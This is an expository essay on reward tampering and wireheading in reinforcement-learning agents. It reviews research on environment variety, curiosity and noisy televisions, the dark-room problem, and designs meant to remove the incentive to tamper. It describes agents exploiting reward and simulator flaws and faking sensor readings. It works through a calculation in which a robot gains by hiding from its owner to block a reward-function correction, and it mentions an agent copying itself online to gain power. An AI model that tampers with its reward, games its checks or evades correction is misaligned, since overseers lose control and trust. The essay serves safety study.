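The pebble example assumes that the agent can't reach the counter that records its pebbles. If it can, raising the count directly is easier than walking to a beach, and the agent has no need to deal with tides, tools or helpers. Complex surroundings don't rule this out, and they may offer more ways to reach the counter.

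Silver and colleagues expect that in a rich enough world, even a single goal such as survival or keeping a battery charged could require a great variety of smaller goals. Keeping a fragile button working for thousands of steps is a similar goal, as is collecting pebbles, so a robot that gives enough weight to distant rewards might learn metalwork to maintain the button.

A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that Silver and colleagues repeat their thesis instead of offering specific evidence for it. The objection is fair for their squirrel and pebble examples, which are thought experiments. They also cite trained agents such as AlphaZero, which learned many aspects of Go from a reward for winning, but they concede that these examples are far narrower than the problems animals face. They also don't guarantee how quickly an agent will learn.

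*Reward Is Not Enough* raises a different difficulty with the example of a young songbird. If better singing brings more reward, that reward also affects how the bird divides its time between practising and looking for food. Because a beginner sings badly, it might give up practising, much as the workshop robot gave up attempting repairs.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the claim more cautiously, saying that in complicated surroundings an agent may often need many different skills to achieve even a simple goal. They also admit that past results count against it. Reinforcement learning in simulators produced experts at Go, poker and StarCraft II, but these agents did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. Systems trained on human text had a much wider range of behaviour, but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver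 and Sutton predict that agents that learn from long streams of real experience will have both this range and the ability to discover knowledge.

### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020 Richard Ngo asked how many environments would lead a learner to general intelligence. He distinguished the *easy paths* hypothesis, that many would, from the *hard paths* hypothesis, that few would, even among elaborate environments with many tasks.

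Ngo explained the difference with a picture that machine-learning researchers often use. The picture is a landscape in which each point is one possible setting of a network's adjustable numbers, and the height is the *loss*, the error that training is meant to reduce. Training moves the network downhill a little at a time. It might not produce general intelligence because generally intelligent networks lie no lower than narrow ones. Or they might lie much lower but beyond a ridge, so training settles in a nearby valley where the network has only narrow skills.

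Both failures can happen in the workshop. With a bare button, a robot that understands radios gets no more reward than one that only presses the button. With a shortcut button and highly rewarded repairs, the skilled robot gets more reward, but a beginner may never learn to do the repairs.

Ngo's main evidence for hard paths was the history of game-playing programs. Programs learned to play chess, Go and StarCraft well without general intelligence, although people had expected chess to require it. The skills they gained from training were useful only in the game.

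Ngo argued that human evolution doesn't show that intelligence arises easily in surroundings nobody designed to produce it. Only intelligent creatures can ask how they became intelligent, so they will always find that their own surroundings were suitable, however rare such surroundings are. He also imagined giving other animals as many neurons as we have, without adding weight or using more energy, and leaving their bodies unchanged. He expected most species to get better at their present way of life but never reach advanced mathematics, perhaps because they live alone or can't handle complex tools. This is a guess, but it shows how much besides brain size may have mattered in our own case.

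The writer Gwern objected that a lack of good environments wasn't holding researchers back. Gwern argued that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator, and that plenty of existing games remained unsolved. Ngo answered that the question was whether better environments would bring general intelligence closer. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times the computing power and much better algorithms.

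The language model GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of a text, yet it could do many different things. This was harder to answer, and Ngo accepted that it made the environment look less important than he had thought. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave more weight to the idea that a suitable environment would be fairly easy to design. GPT-3's success doesn't show that a learner can do without variety, though, because a huge collection of text is extremely varied. Predicting the next word may take grammar in one sentence and arithmetic in another.

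### Obstacle courses

Reinforcement learners have also picked up skills they were not rewarded for in varied surroundings. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies mainly by rewarding forward speed. The bodies were a two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane, a four-legged body and a humanoid with 21 powered joints. Each episode had a new course with obstacles such as hurdles, gaps, platforms and walls.

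The walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The four-legged body learned to steer around walls and to tell obstacles it could climb from those it had to avoid. The researchers gave no separate reward for jumping, crouching or turning. On a flat track, an agent could earn the same reward without any of these skills.

Walkers trained on hurdles also coped better than those trained on flat ground with some unfamiliar conditions, such as changes in friction or slope. But a walker could learn to clear hurdles only if it sometimes cleared one by chance. Walkers improved faster on courses where the hurdles grew gradually taller than on courses that mixed high and low ones.

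The humanoid was less reliable and tended to get stuck in odd-looking gaits. The reward was also slightly more complex than forward speed, since the researchers penalised effort and gave the humanoid a bonus for staying upright. Heess and colleagues do not claim that varied surroundings are sufficient, and their agents learned only ways of getting along a track.

### Hide-and-seek

Opponents can provide variety too. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. After a preparation period, each hider earned 1 unit per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Nobody earned anything for touching a box, but the agents went through six stages:

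| What the agents learned | Episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | about 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | about 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | about 380 million |
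| Hiders lock every box before building | later |

Each new strategy defeated one that had been working. The hiders could easily earn reward with a shelter until the seekers learned to use ramps. An agent alone with a button can keep pressing it, but these agents had opponents who kept learning to counter the easy option. Varied arenas also mattered, because the agents went through fewer stages when the researchers randomised the arena less.

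Agents rode boxes by exploiting a quirk in the simulator that let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were gripping. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage.

The agents' skills were narrower than the table suggests. Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tasks with the same kinds of object and let them keep learning. On three tasks, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and finished slightly better than agents that started from scratch or had trained by seeking out unfamiliar situations. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than those that started from scratch, even though hiders had built shelters in hide-and-seek. The researchers suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily, and doubted that the game would produce a seventh stage.

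### XLand

DeepMind's XLand varied the goals as well as the surroundings. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on about 700,000 games in simulated 3D worlds. The goals combined simple relations, such as holding one object while standing near another. An agent earned 1 unit of reward for each step its goal was satisfied, and an episode lasted 900 steps.

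Some possible tasks were much like pressing a button. For example, an agent whose goal was to be near a purple sphere only had to stand still if it started beside one. If the sphere was out of sight, the agent had to search for it, and might also have to remember a route or stop the sphere from rolling away.

The researchers therefore filtered the tasks as the agents improved. They tried out each proposed task with ten episodes of the agent's play and ten of random play, and kept it only if:

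- the agent seldom scored highly on it already;
- the agent was very likely to do better than random play;
- random play scored badly.

In one of the paper's examples, the filter rejects a task if random play earns even 5 of the 900 units. That rule would exclude most tasks with a button within easy reach. Removing the filter alone cut performance by about 65 percent.

Another problem was that an agent whose goal was already satisfied had good reason to leave everything alone, since moving an object might end the reward. For the first two generations of agents, the researchers instead rewarded any change in whether the goal was satisfied, so the agent had to achieve the goal, undo it and achieve it again. This greatly improved exploration, and the agents earned some reward on 91 percent of the test tasks, though they earned little on many of them. Later generations went back to the ordinary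 reward. The method works best where undoing a goal takes some skill, since a workshop robot rewarded in this way might just switch its button on and off.

The final agents earned some reward on every test task a person could solve. They could also play games the researchers had kept out of training, including capture the flag. In one world without the usual ramp, an agent threw objects about until a slab landed partly on a ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had been looking for a way up or just moving objects around when it was stuck.

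However, earning some reward is an easy standard to meet, and all XLand tasks share the same controls, physics and small vocabulary of goals. The agents showed a wide range of behaviour, but only within this one artificial universe.

### Language models in many environments

Language models start with a much wider range, and researchers now train them to act in shops, search engines and games that they operate through text. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains in points were:

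| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions by searching) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environments it had trained in and 3 points in others. After training on BabyAI, its shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

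Differences in difficulty were much less of a barrier than the change from shopping to housework. Training on only the easier WebShop tasks raised the same model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The untrained model scored 44.1 on the easier tasks, so it still had plenty to learn from them. Training on harder tasks often produced larger gains, but not in every environment. Training on a mixture of environments gave a better overall balance.

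Researchers sometimes mean different things by varied training. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to expand training: collecting more attempts at existing tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building environments with different rules. It argues that today's agents often fail when the rules change because they train in a narrow set of fixed environments. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes also varying the *harness*, the software through which a model receives information and uses tools.

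Training on more environments seems to help. *EnvFactory* (2026) compares training sets of 50, 75 and 85 environments for models of three sizes, and performance on unfamiliar tool-use tasks rose with each increase. The paper reports diminishing returns, but the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller second gain was to be expected. The larger sets presumably also contained more tasks, so it is hard to attribute the gains to the number of environments alone.

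*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 artificial problems spread over four kinds of programming exercise. The model did better on mathematics tests than the same model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The artificial set was smaller, so quantity can't explain the result, but the artificial problems may have had advantages other than variety.

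Varied goals can also help within a single world. *State2State* (2026) describes training a model to reach many target situations in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment, and then testing it in ALFWorld. This training transferred better than the same number of steps on human-written ScienceWorld tasks. Targets found by random exploration also worked better than those found by a strong language model, apparently because they were deeper and more diverse. The result fits the theorem linking competence at many goals to a world model, although the experiment didn't test for one.

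The surroundings don't have to be realistic. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), models trained by searching for facts about fictional worlds became better at real searches. The invented facts were useless outside those worlds, so the models must have learned something about how to search, though that is still one kind of skill.

Designers can also build a broad agent from narrow ones. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), researchers trained separate experts in discovering equations, controlling systems and navigating grids, then used them to teach a single 27-billion-parameter model. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) describes one network that reached more than 80 percent of a specialist's performance in over 1,600 environments. Because the network had trained in all of them, this shows that it can hold many skills but doesn't show whether it can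 learn new ones unaided.

Training a model for a single application doesn't always narrow its abilities. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) reports that after such training, a model's scores on unrelated tests, including code editing and mathematics, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Its score on a test of following instructions in several languages rose from 74.3 to 76.0. However, the model had these abilities before the training.

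### Why difficulty isn't enough

Hard tasks alone have produced narrow experts. A wide range of behaviour has also required variety and no easy way to get the reward. If the workshop robot were given only one very difficult model of radio to mend, it would probably become an expert on that model. Adding clocks and toasters would give it more to learn, but only if mending them brought more reward than pressing the button.

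At γ = 0.99, a ten-step repair must earn more than 10 units to beat pressing the 1-unit button. If each repair earns only 5 units, pressing remains the best policy even if the owner adds a thousand kinds of appliance.

Shortcuts to reward can also be hard to find in advance. XLand's filter can catch a button that random play would hit, but not one that takes skill to reach. Box riding appeared only after hundreds of millions of games, so ten episodes of random play would be very unlikely to reveal it. Once an agent had mastered such a trick, the task would look solved, and the filter would drop it without showing how the agent had earned its high scores. If varied training also encourages reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* predicts, the agents with the widest range of behaviour may be the best at finding shortcuts that their designers missed.

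## Can the goal be specified so that pressing does not pay?

Designers can specify a goal so that pressing doesn't pay, provided that they want something other than presses. The table sorts four examples by how hard the wanted task is and whether the reward matches it:

| | The reward matches what the designers want | The reward doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | A robot gets reward for pressing a button, and its owner wants the button pressed | A robot gets reward for pushing rocks into a corner, but its owner wants diamonds there |
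| Hard task | A program gets reward for winning at chess and can't alter its score | A robot is supposed to repair radios but also gets reward for pressing a button |

If the owner wants button presses and gets them, the specification needs no fixing, and only a harder task would make the robot's behaviour more varied. But an owner who wanted radios repaired and rewarded only presses has to add a reward for repairs, which turns the bare button into a shortcut button. A shortcut button is a failure of specification, so a better specification might fix it.

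A reward that matches the intended goal can also stop matching it as the agent improves. Everitt and Hutter point out that a moderately intelligent chess agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will alter its sensors so that they always report a win. Penalizing each press worked for Metoyer's agents after limiting the reward from pressing had failed. But it works only while the designers control the reward for pressing, since an agent that can rewrite its reward can also remove the penalty.

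### Scoring the future with the present reward function

One remedy is to make the agent score its plans by its present standard, which is what kept the robot from replacing its own utility function. Everitt and colleagues apply this to reward functions that either the agent or its user can change. If Sₜ is the state of the workshop at step t and Θₜ the reward function installed at that step, an ordinary learner at step k maximises

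R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

and the modified agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose this, in 2007, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to check what such an agent has reason to do. In these diagrams, an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. An ordinary learner has two kinds of path:

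- action → state of the workshop → reward
- action → reward function → reward

The path through the workshop is the one the owner wants. The path through the reward function is tampering, and scoring plans with the present function removes it, because a later function no longer affects the score. A longer path remains:

- action → later reward function → later action → state of the workshop → reward

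Changing a robot's reward function changes how it will act, and therefore how much reward it can expect as measured by its current function. Suppose the robot gets 30 units per radio it repairs, each radio takes 20 steps, and the owner now wants to switch it to repairing clocks. At γ = 0.99, repairing radios forever is worth 136 units under the current function, and repairing clocks is worth nothing. If hiding from the owner for ten steps would prevent the switch, the delay would reduce the 136 units by only 13, so the robot should hide.

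To avoid this, designers can make the agent plan as if its present reward function will determine all its later actions. The longer path then disappears, and the robot has no reason to resist the switch or bring it about. Everitt and colleagues work out the best policies in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent starts with a mistaken reward for rocks, which the user corrects if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary learner makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects both. An agent that accounts for future reward changes avoids the user and collects rocks, while one that ignores them accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

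An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function also won't protect a good one from accidents. The proofs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if people can inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

For the workshop, a simpler and more important limitation is that the method protects whatever reward function the designers installed, including a bad one. If the present function counts pulses on the wire, pressing the button scores as well as before. The method also doesn't stop an agent from feeding false information to a good function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

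### Treating reward as evidence

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that must learn their utility function from experience. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* sets out the rule for choosing an action. The agent weights each possible future by how likely the action makes it, and scores that future using the beliefs about utility the agent would have there. Scoring futures this way leaves a loophole, because the agent can steer towards a future where the evidence favours a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

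Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning* applies this idea to reward and tries to close the loophole. The agent treats each reward as evidence of the current situation's value under the true utility function. To adapt their chess example to the workshop, suppose the robot thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its owner wants the radios mended, which would make mended radios worth 1 and stripped radios −1. It gives the remaining one-third chance to the owner wanting them stripped for parts, which would reverse those values. Pressing the button sets the reward to 1 whatever the robot has done.

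| Plan | Value without a constraint | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Mend the radios | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Strip the radios | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Mend the radios and press | 1 | forbidden |
| Strip the radios and press | 1 | forbidden |

Without a constraint, a robot that strips the radios and then reads a reward of 1 infers that the owner wanted parts. It therefore has no reason to prefer mending, and has reason to strip if that is quicker. Everitt and Hutter prove that, for any unconstrained value learner, the expected utility of an action always equals its expected reward, so such a learner is as prone to wireheading as an ordinary reinforcement learner.

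Their constraint compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the robot will observe reward r in situation s. C(r | s) is the probability that situation s is really worth r, given the robot's present beliefs about what its owner wants. The robot may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every situation s that the action might lead to. After mending the radios and pressing, the robot is certain to observe a 1, but it gives only a two-thirds chance that mended radios are worth 1. The two numbers differ, so the constraint rules out the press. Among the permitted actions, the observed reward drops out of the calculation, and the robot picks whatever does best by its present beliefs about the owner.

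The robot can still learn. If it mends the radios and receives −1, it finds out that the owner wanted parts. The constraint only stops it from choosing an action on the basis of knowing in advance what the evidence will show. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Wireheading is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

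They tested the method in a toy model with 20 situations. Each situation paired one of five underlying states with one of four ways of reporting the reward: unchanged, with its sign reversed, always as −3, or always as 3. An agent could go straight to any situation. The ordinary learner always chose one that reported 3. The constrained agent used two situations known to report the reward unchanged to estimate the probability of each of ten utility functions. Under most settings, the constraint then allowed it to choose only situations that reported the reward unchanged.

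The toy model confirms that the rule can work, but it requires a lot from the designers, who have to list the candidate utility functions and identify some situations where the reward is certainly genuine. The theorem also covers only one action followed by one reward, whereas the robot at the button acts thousands of times.

The people who supply the evidence are another weak point. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, notes that an agent learning its utility function from humans could have a reason to give them a drug that made its job easier. Everitt and colleagues discuss a possible answer, in which the agent serves the reward function that its owner would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Drugging the owner then gains the agent nothing, because the owner in that hypothetical case is sober.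 But the agent still has to predict what the sober owner would have chosen, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent eager for information about people's preferences might interrogate them by force.

### Valuing the radios instead of the signals

A robot that cares about radios has less to gain from faking evidence about them. Dewey called one agent of this kind an *observation-utility maximiser*. It applies its own utility function to the observations it expects, instead of predicting what number a reward program will produce, so it gains nothing by rewriting that program. According to *Embedded Agency*, a reinforcement learner works to defeat each new safeguard against wireheading, but with this design "the problem vanishes".

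Specifying the goal differently can remove the incentive to tamper with the reward, but an agent that judges success by its observations can still fake them, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did with the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function with access to the agent's whole history could prevent this in principle, by giving reward only while the agent followed a policy known to do the job. But anyone who knew such a policy could program it directly instead of training a learner.

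Hibbard calculates utility from the agent's world model. The agent first infers a model of its surroundings from its actions and observations, then scores the state of the world that the model describes. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares how they are doing. A film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him, because he would know it was a film.

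He proves the point for one simple agent. Its world has three on-off variables that run through a repeating pattern, with a 1 percent chance of a slip at each step. The agent gets 1 unit of utility whenever it correctly guesses a variable it can't observe directly. Its best policy is to leave its observations alone, because if it overwrote them, it would miss the slips, lose track of the pattern, and have to guess blindly, which yields only 0.5 units on average.

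In the same way, a workshop robot that values working radios gains nothing from taping a picture of them over its camera. Its model includes the tape, and the picture would make it harder to see which radios still need attention. But this protection depends on the robot needing to look. Hibbard notes that in a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model places no extra value on further observation.

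Connecting the utility function to the model is harder. Designers have to write a description such as "working radio" before they know how the robot will represent radios. Hibbard acknowledges that the description may match nothing in the finished model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. A description that does match can also stop working after retraining. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90 percent confidence in one of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1). If retraining reverses the order to (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

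Designers can combine these remedies in an agent that uses its current reward function to evaluate its beliefs about the world and plans as if neither its model nor its reward function would change. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, such an agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or with the information it receives. They add that specifying a good reward remains a problem. The boat in the lagoon, for example, hit real targets, so it would have kept circling even with an accurate model of them.

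### Hiding the reward

The designs so far require control over how the agent plans. Trainers without that control could hide the reward, as in the email example from *Reward button alignment*. In the workshop, the robot would put each finished radio on a shelf, and the owner would test it and deliver the reward during a pause. Ideally, the robot would come to value finishing good radios.

The robot might come to value full shelves instead of mended radios. If it shelves only radios it has mended, training can't distinguish the two aims. Hiding the button press also doesn't improve the owner's tests, so the five-step trick that gets some broken radios through inspection would still earn reward.

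The wire also has to stay out of reach. A robot that touches it once while exploring gets a conspicuous event immediately followed by reward, which is what the trainers were trying to avoid. Byrnes doesn't consider this a good plan even if the button is well hidden, because he expects an advanced agent trained this way to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

### Curiosity and the television

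Designers might avoid the button altogether by giving the agent a reward that it calculates for itself, usually one for curiosity. A curious agent predicts what it will observe next and gets more reward the more wrong its prediction is. Familiar things soon stop giving it reward, so it has to seek out new ones. A button that does nothing unexpected would therefore yield little reward after a few presses.

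Rewarding curiosity alone works surprisingly well. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained this way in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. One version outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, though it received no reward for points. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent discovered 11 levels. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

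Burda and colleagues then tested a known weakness, the *noisy-TV problem*, in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the reward consistently.

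A better world model wouldn't solve this. Suppose the reward for an observation is its *surprisal*, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent gave it. An agent that knows a corridor perfectly gives the next view a probability of 1 and gets no reward. If the television has eight equally likely channels, even a perfect model can give each one only a probability of 1/8, so every change of channel earns 3 bits for ever. The curious workshop robot could also get endless reward without a television, by tuning a working radio between stations and listening to the hiss.

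The usual solution is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this was also the first proposed solution, which Schmidhuber published in 1991. The agent can't get better at predicting random noise, so noise gives it no reward.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) put this into practice with two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the error would have been before the latest round of training. The reward is the predicted earlier error minus the present error, both on a logarithmic scale. They compared seven methods on a task where a car has to explore a valley and one optional action replaces its view with random numbers. Adding this action reduced the share of the valley that their agent explored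 by 12 percent, compared with 33 to 86 percent for the other methods.

Hou and colleagues' agent lost its advantage without the distraction, exploring 77 percent of the valley while four of the six rival methods explored more. With the distraction, it explored 67 percent and the best rival 61 percent, a small lead given that each method had only five runs and the results varied widely. Hou and colleagues call robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested curiosity methods in a maze where the agent carries a television and can watch it at any time. Only one of them outperformed an agent with no curiosity, and the television still attracted that one more than anything else did.

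Even a perfect version of this drive wouldn't make the robot useful. The robot would study a broken radio until it stopped learning from it, then move on without fixing it.

### The dark room

Some theories of the brain start from the opposite drive. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* holds that living things act to keep their surprise low, where surprise is again the improbability of what they sense. Critics object that an animal could do this by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there. The room satisfies this drive completely and takes no skill, just as the television does for curiosity.

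In a 2012 dialogue, Thornton, Friston and Clark argue over this *dark-room problem*. Friston replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects. The dark room minimises H(s), the average unpredictability of the sensations themselves, whereas his principle concerns H(s | m), their unpredictability under the agent's model m. Suppose the workshop robot's model gives darkness a probability of 1 percent and divides the rest equally among eight ordinary scenes. Darkness then carries 6.6 bits of surprise and each ordinary scene about 3, so the robot should leave the lights on. Friston adds that some animals do live in caves, and that evolution has given them models suited to it.

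The reply works only if the expectations don't change. If the robot sits in the dark until its model assigns darkness a 99 percent probability, the surprise falls to about 0.01 bits and the robot no longer has a reason to leave. Hunger wouldn't necessarily drive an animal out either, as Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), because growing hungrier in a dark room is perfectly predictable. A thirsty person who expects to drink can remove the mismatch either by drinking or by no longer expecting to, so we still need to explain why people usually drink.

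Friston answers that some expectations resist revision. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, say that predictions about basic bodily needs come with high confidence from birth, and that habits and other people can strengthen other predictions. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue instead that an agent that keeps its errors low over the long term will be curious, and that curiosity will lead it out of the room. Sun and Firestone had anticipated this argument and doubted that it explains everything people do. For example, people ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and it isn't clear that either improves their predictions.

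They also worry that the appeal to fixed expectations explains too much. If people leave dark rooms because they expect to leave, we could equally say that they dance because they expect not to stand still. Noam Chomsky similarly criticized the psychologist B. F. Skinner for saying that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. In the 2012 dialogue, Clark already feared that Friston's principle was compatible with too many ways of life to explain any particular one.

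This flexibility is less of a defect for a robot's designer, who can choose what the robot expects. A robot with a fixed expectation that every radio on the bench works will be surprised by a broken one and may mend it. But that expectation is a goal specification in another form, and it also allows a shortcut, because the robot could avoid the surprise by never switching the radios on.
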